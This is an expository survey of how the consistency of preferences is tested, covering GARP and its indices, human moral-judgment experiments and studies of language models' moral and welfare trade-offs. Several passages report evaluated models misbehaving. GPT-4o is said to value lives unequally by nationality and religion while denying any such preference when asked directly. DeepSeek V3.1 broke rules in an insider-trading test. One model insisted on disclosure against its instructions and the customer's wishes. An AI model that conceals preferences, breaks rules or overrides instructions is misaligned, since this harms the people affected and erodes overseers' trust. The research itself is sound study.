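On the first occasion, the agent gave 2 and 4. It could instead have given 4 and 2 using only 8 of its budget of 10, and used the remaining 2 to help someone further. If it chose the best available option, then giving 2 and 4 must be better than giving 4 and 2. By the same reasoning, its second choice implies that giving 4 and 2 is better, so the two choices are inconsistent.

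With more than two decisions, a contradiction may appear only through a chain of choices. Choosing x reveals that x is at least as good as y if y cost no more than x at the time, and strictly better if y cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of choices reveals x to be at least as good as y, the agent never chooses y when x would have cost less. One can test this by making a table like the one above for all the decisions, noting which of the chosen options the agent could have afforded each time, and following the chains. Fast algorithms exist for this.

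Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if some function that always favours larger benefits could explain it, with every choice giving the highest value that the agent could afford. The theorem turns the search for such a function into a search for numbers. For each decision t, with costs pₜ and chosen benefits xₜ, one needs a value Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which represents the value of extra money. For every pair of decisions s and t, these must satisfy

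Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

where pₜ·xₛ is what the benefits chosen at s would have cost at t. In the example, the first budget gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and the second gives U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, the lowest of the values Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all decisions is a function that explains the record.

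### How serious is a violation?

A GARP test shows only whether a record contains a violation, and a long record will often contain a small one. Economists have therefore proposed several measures of how severe the violations are.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index allows the agent to waste part of its budget. For a given fraction e, a choice counts as better than another option only if that option cost less than e times what the agent spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected option cost 8 out of 10, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 means that the record satisfies GARP, apart from borderline cases.

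In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed measuring how much money someone could extract from the agent. A trader could buy each set of benefits when it cost 8 and sell it to the agent when it cost 10, for a total profit of 4. The money pump index divides this profit by what the agent spent, which gives 4/20 = 0.2. The loss matters to a charity even without a trader. If the agent had swapped its two choices, each group would still have received 6 units in all, but the charity would have spent only 16 instead of 20.

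The Houtman-Maks index is the largest number of decisions that are consistent with one another. Here it is 1 out of 2, because either decision alone satisfies GARP but the two together do not. In a long record, the index can help find a few unusual decisions, but it discards decisions without regard to the size of their violations.

The indices can disagree about the same agent. In the second case below, the rejected options cost 9.9 and 6 instead of 8 each.

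| | Rejected options cost 8 and 8 | Rejected options cost 9.9 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Money pump index | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The efficiency index looks almost perfect in the second case because it depends only on the smallest waste in the cycle. Accepting a waste of 1 percent removes the contradiction, so the much larger waste on the other occasion doesn't affect the index. The money pump index adds up the waste on both occasions. Echenique and colleagues constructed a cycle of three purchases for which the efficiency index is 1 while the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the first suggests no waste and the second nearly total waste. Reporting both is therefore best.

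A long record can contain a vast number of cycles, each with its own money pump index. Echenique and his co-authors calculated that 26 purchases have about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) showed that finding the average or median index is computationally hard, and therefore impractical for large datasets.

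Errors in the recorded costs can also produce violations. Echenique and his co-authors calculate how large a money pump such errors could create for a consistent agent, assuming extra money was equally valuable on each occasion. In the two-budget example, independent errors with a standard deviation of σ in each unit cost would create a money pump larger than about 6.6σ only 5 percent of the time. The observed money pump is 4, so errors are an unlikely explanation if σ is below about 0.6. The test is cautious and can miss real inconsistencies.

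### Could the agent have failed?

A budget test has little power if the budgets make contradictions unlikely. If costs never change and only the budget grows, an agent that spends everything cannot violate GARP, however it divides the money. Even with the two budgets in the example, an agent that chose at random would rarely violate GARP. On each budget line, it would have to pick a point from the third that the other budget could also pay for. The chance of doing this both times is 1 in 9 (1/3 × 1/3).

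One solution is to compare the agent's score with those of many simulated agents that choose at random from the same options. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, did this with 161 rounds of moral questions. In each round, a model chose from 100 randomly drawn sets of answers. The answers it would have preferred might not have been among them, which could make even a consistent model violate GARP. The comparison is fair because the random agents faced the same sets. Beating 95 percent of them shows that a model was more consistent than chance, but it doesn't show that the model had a single ranking.

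### Pooled records and missing context

Pooling choices can create cycles, as it did for the first adviser, but it can also hide them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse preferences on the other half. Its preferences are cyclic every day, but over many days it chooses each option half the time in every pair, so its pooled choices satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Testing each day separately would reveal the cycles.

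A record may also omit the circumstance that explains an apparent contradiction. The agent with two budgets might have given group 2 more on the first occasion because of an emergency there, and then tried to even out the totals. If so, its second choice was right, because it brought both groups to 6, and any other division of the second budget would have left one group with less. In terms of running totals, the agent chose 2 and 4, then 6 and 6. The first budget was too small to give both groups 6, so the two choices are consistent.

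But describing the choices this way makes the test useless for a single sequence. If an agent always spends its whole budget and never takes benefits away, every later total was unavailable earlier, so the agent can never violate GARP. Testing an agent that takes history into account requires starting it many times from different totals and checking whether one ranking explains what it does next. This is easy with software but rarely possible with a public record.

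The agent may also have misunderstood its options. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI agent that has a consistent ranking but may overlook options or consider some that are not on the list. They assume only that when a list grows, the agent still considers everything it considered before. Suppose it picks programme B when offered A and B, but A when offered A, B and C. It may prefer A and have overlooked it on the shorter list. Offering A alone can test this. If the agent picks A, then by the assumption it also considered A when offered A and B, and no ranking can explain all three choices.

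Passing any of these tests shows only that the choices fit at least one ranking, and they often fit many. In an example from Kops and Tsakas, the choices show that the agent prefers one option to another, but not where the third option ranks. An agent may therefore agree with a charity's directors in every recorded case and disagree in the next one. The tests also don't measure whether a ranking is good, so an agent that spent both budgets entirely on group 1 would receive a perfect score on every index.

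## Experiments on people

Researchers have run several of these tests on people. Most people come close to following a single ranking when they answer all the questions in one sitting, but their answers to hard questions often change when someone asks again a few days later.

### Giving money away

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A token might be worth three points to the person who kept it and one to the other student, or the reverse, so giving the other student a point meant giving up more money in some decisions than in others. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision. Most students made eight decisions, and those in the last session made 11.

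Only 18 of the 176 violated GARP. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation, and only three had a critical cost efficiency index below 0.95. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78 percent violated GARP with eight decisions and 95 percent with 11.

The test was easy for some students, because 40 kept every token and could not have failed. Among the other 136, there were only 18 violations. Andreoni and Miller also simulated students by taking each choice from a different real student, and 76 percent of these simulated students failed with eight decisions. The real students therefore passed because each followed their own view, and these views differed widely. For example, 25 students always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them.

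Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected many more decisions from each person by letting people choose from a graph on a computer screen. The extra decisions made the test harder to pass. In an earlier version with the same title, Kariv and Markovits (2005) reported that ordinary demand theory explained people's behaviour very well. Participants' preferences ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian (concerned only with whoever has less) to perfectly selfish.

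The 2007 experiments also included budgets that a participant divided between themselves and two other people. These separate how much someone gives away from how they divide it between the other two, which is closer to what an allocating agent does. A person who keeps everything is consistent, but their choices don't show how they would weigh one stranger's welfare against another's.

### Civilians and soldiers

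In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) studied choices in which the person deciding had no stake. They asked 1,745 people to imagine a war that country A is certain to win. If A bombs country B's civilians, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die without bombing, and every civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers. People chose how many civilians, if any, it would be right to sacrifice.

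Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged all 21 again with a different description of who was willing to fight. In one description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Depending on the description, 71 to 78 percent of people never violated GARP. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations, and those who drew each answer from real people's answers to the same question had a median of 45. Anyone who always spared every civilian, or always sacrificed all of them, would automatically have no violations. But about 60 percent of those who chose compromises also had none, compared with about 38 percent of simulated people who followed a ranking perfectly except for one random slip.

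Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers under each description. The table shows the exchange rate each function implies when equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, and the best choice it implies in the version with 6 million soldiers at risk.

| Description | Soldiers' lives equal to one civilian's | Civilians spared (of 4 million) | Soldiers saved (of 6 million) |
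|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.98 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Neither group was willing | 1.25 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 2.1 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

The ranking clearly depended on the description, and 78 percent of people changed at least some of their judgments. This is not a fault if consent matters morally, and most people changed in the direction one would expect if it does. In every version, 69 percent of people let no more members of a group die when the group was unwilling than when it was willing. Fewer than 1 percent of simulated people, whose answers were drawn from those of the real people, met this condition.

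The same change would be a fault if it came from something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. An agent that valued one civilian as much as 2.1 soldiers might let 2,000 soldiers die to spare 1,000 civilians. If it lowered that rate to 1.25 the next day and sacrificed 1,000 civilians to save 1,500 soldiers, the two decisions together would lose 500 soldiers without saving any civilians overall.

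Psychologists disagree about what produces these judgments, but the judgments are consistent whichever explanation is right. Guzmán and colleagues attribute them to an intuitive system that weighs moral values, and argue against Greene's theory that emotion and reasoning compete. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that his theory cannot explain compromises that are also consistent.

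### Comparing moral wrongs

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgments form cycles. Their 28 participants compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, two at a time. Each participant's answers fitted both a single ranking with errors and a mixture of rankings without cycles. But the single-ranking model performed poorly when it allowed few errors. The statistical comparison favoured the mixture, which suggests that people were uncertain about their rankings.

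The result is limited evidence of consistency, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would, in the long run, also fit both models that everyone fit. Only the model that allows few errors would rule out coin-tossing, and the data rejected that model. With 28 people, the results are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent in the wider population.

Wasson and colleagues report that most people in the study considered physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad. They point out that experiments on people have to pool answers from repeated trials, so pooling may have hidden some inconsistency in this study too.

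### Changing the order or the question

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a literature review, includes order among the morally irrelevant factors that affect people's verdicts. In some cases it describes, people's judgment of whether an action is acceptable depends on where the action comes in a series of stories. An agent that learned from these verdicts could therefore pick up a preference that came from the order of the stories.

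In the war experiment, each question probably had little effect on the answer to the next. Each person saw the 21 versions in random order, so strong effects of this kind would have produced many GARP violations. The first few questions could still have influenced which ranking a person settled on. A GARP test would not detect this, because someone who keeps to an arbitrary initial ranking chooses consistently afterwards.

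Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies with 719 people on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. People's judgments of which of two actions was more moral could reverse depending on the type of question, or on whether they evaluated the actions together or separately. The same doctors may therefore prioritize patients in a different order when they rate them one at a time than when they compare them directly.

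### The same patients on another day

People often regard stability over time as a typical feature of moral judgment, but Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, noted that little research had tested it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested it in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 questions, nearly all of them choices between two imaginary patients who needed the same kidney. The same six choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

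The larger of their two studies analysed data from 52 people. One of the repeated choices was between two patients. The first would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Overall, participants chose the first patient 53 percent of the time.

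People gave their own most common answer more than 99 percent of the time on the three easy questions and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial ones. Someone who chose each of 20 answers by tossing a coin would do so about 59 percent of the time. These figures and their spread imply that two answers from the same person to a controversial question would conflict about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

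Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. They changed their answers more often when the weights they gave to the patients' characteristics made the two patients nearly equal. A person who is indifferent between two patients can pick either without contradicting themselves, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

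They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they did the same with simulated people who always followed one fixed rule.

| Average agreement between models | First study (19 people) | Second study (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
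| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

Even the fixed rule did not reach 100 percent, because one session's answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. Real people scored 7 to 9 points lower than the fixed rule, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, so occasional slips by real people could explain some of the gap. Even so, people agreed with their own answers from another day only about 6 points more than they agreed with somebody else's.

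A larger study makes it less likely that slips explain the whole gap. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Random slips alone would not cause this, because they should be as common after one day as after ten.

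Some participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic. Both kidney studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so doctors making real decisions might be more stable, or unstable for different reasons.

### A consistent ranking that shifts

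These findings are compatible because GARP and tests for cycles can only detect contradictions among the answers they are applied to. A person can have a consistent ranking each day, but a different one from day to day. Someone who ranked the health charity's programmes A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Tuesday, and C, A, B on Wednesday would pass a test on any one day, but over the three days could make the same three choices as the charity's agent.

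None of these studies shows that people's rankings form such a neat cycle. The kidney studies found most of the changes in close cases, so a person whose choices form a cycle will usually lose little by their own standards, although a patient who misses a transplant is harmed just as much when the case is close.

### Training software on these judgments

Developers who want software to reflect people's moral views usually survey each person only once. If they fit a fixed weighted score to the answers, the software's choices cannot form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), however unstable the person's answers were. But the weights may depend on the day of the survey. Two hospitals that surveyed the same doctor in different weeks could build systems that are each consistent but give a kidney to different patients.

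Instability also limits how accurate such a system can be. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 86 percent of the time, a system that always gives the same answer can match them at most 86 percent of the time. Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants and found error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four comparisons, error rates for the least stable group also rose as participants answered more questions after the training data ended.

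Adding easy questions wouldn't help much, because many different sets of weights give the same answer to them. Developers need close cases to tell the sets apart, and those are the cases in which people change their minds. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey can be enough when preferences are clear, but recommend repeating hard questions on different days when a decision is as serious as who gets a kidney.

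Repeating a question can show that a person's answer has changed, but not why. If they made a mistake, averaging their answers makes sense. If they thought it over and changed their mind, the latest answer should count for more, and if they were tired by the last session, it should count for less. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices. They also suggest telling people where their answers conflict, so that people can say which answer they stand by.

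## Experiments on language models

Experiments on LLMs give conflicting results. Some studies find almost no cycles in models' choices, while others find that rewording a question or swapping the order of the options reverses the answer. Much of the conflict arises because the studies averaged different numbers of answers before testing for consistency.

### Fitting one ranking to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike. A model saw two outcomes and had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the two outcomes and combined the answers from both orders.

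There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them and concentrated on outcomes that seemed nearly equal in value. They then gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible with the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 92 percent of the time.

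The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for an agent that tosses a coin for every pair. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with religions, animals, countries and policies as the outcomes. The fitted values predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, and the models again passed checks for transitivity.

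These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. A model that ranked all 500 outcomes perfectly, but chose at random whenever two of them were within 25 places of each other, would decide about a tenth of all pairs by chance. Yet only about 0.4 percent of randomly drawn triples would form a cycle, because a cycle needs at least two close pairs. The underlying ranking would still predict about 95 percent of the model's choices between random pairs. Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on close pairs, so their test was probably harder than one using random pairs. But an agent that allocates care will spend most of its time on close cases, because nobody needs its help with obvious ones.

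### Exchange rates between lives

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where U(N) is the value of N lives. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is constant. With a = 1 and a b that is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

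Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued one atheist's life at about ten Christians' lives. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring any country's people when asked directly.

These rates are welfare weights, but the method cannot show whether they are consistent. The rates all come from one set of fitted curves, so they always multiply to 1 around a loop of comparisons if the quantities carry over from one comparison to the next, even though rates taken directly from the model's answers might not. The researchers also left out any group whose curve fitted poorly, which removes the cases where a stable rate is least likely.

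Because a can differ between groups, an agent that applies the curves to many separate decisions can also make choices that depend on how people are divided into cases. Suppose N lives are worth ln N in group X and 2 ln N in group Y. If the agent must choose between saving 90 people in X and 10 in Y, it saves the 10, because 2 ln 10 = 4.6 and ln 90 = 4.5. If the same people are split into five cases, each with 18 from X and 2 from Y, it saves the 18 every time, because 2 ln 2 = 1.4 and ln 18 = 2.9. An agent could avoid this by applying the curves to running totals, as the clinic's ledger did.

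Critics objected to the wording of the prompt, which describes the two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and doesn't make clear that choosing one rules out the other. A model might be comparing what two pieces of news imply about the world rather than deciding whom to save. One critic rewrote the prompt so that the options excluded each other and reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models' preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. GPT-4o-mini also chose saving lives over receiving $30 more than 99.9 percent of the time, whichever option came first. A member of the original team replied that the new wording described different outcomes, so different values were to be expected, but agreed that the models have no single utility function.

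Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave outcomes similar values when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put the questions after long extracts from software projects. The researchers measured similarity by correlation across outcomes, which can stay high even when many pairs of outcomes with close values swap ranks.

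Changing a model's role may affect its trade-offs more than adding irrelevant text does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different deployment contexts. It then extended the test to 50 outcomes, including one death averted or one year of life added in each of seven regions. Choices between pairs show only the differences between values, so the study set the value of "no change" to zero in every context to make the contexts comparable. If trade-off rates depend on the role, a health charity would need to measure them with its own instructions and case files in place, because it would learn little from rates measured without a role.

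### Moral questions with restricted answers

In a study revised in April 2025, Seror found much less consistency. He asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. The statements were about withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent for society's benefit, risking harm to a few people to save many, and restricting people's freedom for the general good.

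Each of the 161 rounds linked a model's five answers by a different constraint, so the model couldn't simply give the answers it preferred. Agreeing more with one statement might mean agreeing less with another in one round, but agreeing more with it in a different round. The constraints work like budgets, so Seror could test the answers with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated random choosers. About two would pass by luck, so at least some of the seven probably had stable preferences. The test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choice at that level. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, passed while many larger ones failed, which doesn't fit the steady improvement with size that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

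The seven models that passed may have been choosing the most neutral answer available rather than weighing the moral questions. Seror estimated each model's ideal answer to each question, and for these seven the estimates were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the most neutral answer would appear consistent in this test.

### One set of choices at a time

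Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked five models to compare stories about violations of seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. They used six groups of stories, from the most severe violations to the mildest, and presented each group in two orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, and they tested each set separately. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output.

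In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers formed a single ranking, far more often than expected by chance. But the model gave at least 90 percent probability to the ranking's answer on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

Even a set of choices without cycles may not reflect a ranking of moral wrongs. In one group of stories, Grok ranked violations of physical care (harming someone physically) as the worst, followed by violations of sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care and loyalty. Swapping the order of the two stories in each pair reversed 18 of its 21 choices, and its ranking became emotional care, authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, physical care and sanctity.

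If a choice reverses when the stories swap places, the model has picked the story in the same position both times. Position therefore outweighed content in 18 of Grok's 21 pairs, yet both sets passed the test for a single ranking. A model that always picked the first story could also pass if the experimenter always listed the principles in the same order, because its ranking would match that order.

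### How averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of LLMs' moral judgments do, and got a very different picture.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking firmly (of 12) | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings (of 12) | Does the average form a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 3 | Yes |
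| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | No |

The four averages that formed rankings also fitted a mixture of rankings. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in the earlier experiment on humans. But none of Gemini's 12 sets fitted even a mixture of rankings, so it could be misleading to conclude from the averages alone that four companies had built models with almost the same moral hierarchy as humans.

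Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. A small example shows how it arises.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% | Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% | Ranking: A, B, C |

Both sets of preferences contain cycles, and neither fits a mixture of rankings. Their average contains a clear ranking because the strongest preferences in each set outweigh the weaker ones that complete the cycles, but no user would have received answers based on that ranking.

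Averaging is reasonable if the agent itself does it. A designer could have the agent consider every case in both orders and act on the combined results, so that the averaged ranking decides who gets help. An agent that considers each case only once will follow whichever ranking the order of the case file produces.

### Do order effects mean that the model is indifferent?

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over both orders of the options on different grounds. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often picked "A" regardless of which outcome "A" stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it must choose one of two letters. Counting such answers as ties helped the fitted values predict held-out choices more accurately across a wide range of models.

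This is good evidence that averages contain information about a model's preferences. But it doesn't show that the rankings Wasson and colleagues found in single sets are reliable. If Grok was indifferent in the 18 pairs that reversed, neither of its two rankings reflected a preference. Ties still matter to patients, because if the charity's agent breaks them by always picking the first option listed, whoever compiles the list decides who gets treatment.

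*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) helps to explain why the order in which options are presented affects some choices and not others. In its experiment, 12 models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models' rankings of the investments stayed fairly stable. But moving an option to a different position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

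An LLM gives each possible answer a score. If answer A scores d higher than answer B, the model chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) at a temperature of 1, a standard setting. Suppose swapping the positions of the answers lowers d by 0.3. If d was 5, the probability of A falls only from 99.3 to 99.1 percent. If d was 0.1, it falls from 52 to 45 percent, and the preferred answer changes to B. Preferences will therefore look less stable in a study with more close comparisons, even if position shifts d by the same amount in every comparison.

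Exchange rates are less stable than rankings. Mazeika and colleagues calculate them from how often a model prefers one outcome to another, so the rate can change if the model's preferences become stronger or weaker, even if it still favors the same outcomes.

### The same facts in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three dilemmas that an agent might face in its work, each ending in a single action. In the first, an agent finds a leak at an industrial plant and must decide whether to intervene or wait for a legal review, as its instructions require. In the second, an agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about data policies, and the agent can answer or send a link, which is the preferred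 option under its instructions.

The researchers wrote five wordings of each dilemma, keeping the facts and figures the same, and varied the stakes over five levels. They ran each combination 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, changing the wording moved the share of runs in which a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, the largest shift for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the summary of results, the largest shift was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models, although the table of model scores lists 46 for Mistral Large and at least 55 for the rest.

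The models responded more sensibly to changes in the stakes. Libert and colleagues measured this by dividing the net change in a model's behaviour, from the lowest stakes to the highest, by the total size of its changes from each level to the next. If a model acted in 20, 40, 60, 50 and 70 percent of runs as the stakes rose, the net change would be 50 points and the total 70, for a score of 0.71. A score of 1 means the model never reversed direction. They also corrected for random variation. The score was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma.

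These scores average over the five wordings, so they can hide reversals within a single wording, as averages did in the experiment on moral principles. A possible explanation for both results is that a model acts only above some threshold, which changes with the wording. If so, a model could give different advice to two customers who are on the same pension and face the same price rise, because an earlier agent had summarised their calls differently.

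Libert and colleagues combined four measures into one score: how stable a model's choices were across wordings, how they responded to stakes, how far they were from 50–50, and whether the model chose the option that everyone concerned preferred when there was one. The score is a geometric mean, so a zero on any measure gives a zero overall.

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
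| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

A high score in one dilemma didn't guarantee a high score in another, and models fell short for different reasons. On data policy, six of the nine models were close to 50–50, so identical runs often ended differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem of disclosing the information almost every time, and it still insisted on disclosure when the legal team warned of errors in the documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online.

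As the researchers stress, three dilemmas are too few to rank the models. The results also depend on settings as well as wording. In a separate test based on insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs when the randomness of its answers was set to the minimum, and in 53.3 percent at a moderate setting.

Telling a model which moral theory to follow doesn't reliably make its answers consistent. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) prompted three small open models to answer as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. The questions concerned conflicts such as fairness versus efficiency, and each was asked in three versions. They translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked these for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78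 percent, depending on the theory and scenario.

The higher figures should be treated with caution. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers, and a poor translation can create or hide a contradiction. The versions of a question also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may have been justified. Libert and colleagues' paraphrases are stronger evidence because they kept every relevant fact the same.

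### Which results concern welfare weights

Most of these experiments don't measure how much one group's welfare counts against another's. Seror asked about agreement with moral statements, and Wasson and colleagues compared kinds of wrongdoing. Stories about disloyalty and unfairness have no common unit, so the answers can't be used to work out an exchange rate. A model may also have good reason to judge disloyalty worse in one pair of stories and unfairness worse in another. Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models agreed with human raters about which principle each story violated or how severely.

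Libert and colleagues' dilemmas mainly weigh people's welfare against instructions or a company's interests. The exchange rates between lives are the most direct evidence on welfare weights. They have a clear unit, and their consistency could be tested much more strictly than by fitting one curve per group.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applied a stricter test to flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms. It assumed that each item has a dollar value and that the benefit of an offer is this value minus the price. If a model's answers imply that room X is worth $40 more than room Y, and Y $30 more than Z, then X and Z should be equally attractive when X costs $70 more. The study asked about the same items in several ways and checked whether one set of dollar values could explain the average answers. It found that the answers were not consistent with each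 other.

The same test would work for healthy years if the experimenter used the quantity from each answer in the next question. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives but not the groups' existing welfare, so their results cannot show whether a model's weights satisfy the curl condition.

### Answers before and after reasoning

Many of these experiments had the models answer without reasoning first. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single-letter answer. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning because they could not read the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Buchanan and Foster compare the answers they collected to people's quick, intuitive judgments.

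The member of Mazeika's team who replied to critics also reported that the exchange rates between lives moved much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering. An agent that makes real allocations will probably reason before it acts, so the ten-to-one rates may not predict its choices well.

But rates close to 1 in this test don't show that reasoning makes a model consistent. A model that reasons first may recognise a question about nationality as a test of bias and answer that all lives are equal. It could still weight patients unequally in a case file that never mentions nationality, for instance by favouring those who live near a large hospital. Written answers also didn't prevent contradictions in Nokhiz and colleagues' experiment, although the models there were small. To find out whether reasoning makes choices more transitive, researchers would have to test the same models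 on the same choices with and without it.

### Whether stated preferences guide actions

Consistent answers are useful to a designer only if the agent acts on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted value a little over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

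In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities. They tested the models on 15 standard tasks that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences, and on three games where an agent's own gain conflicts with other people's. The games were about contributing to a common fund, averting a shared risk, and using a shared resource. They estimated separately from the tasks and the games how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

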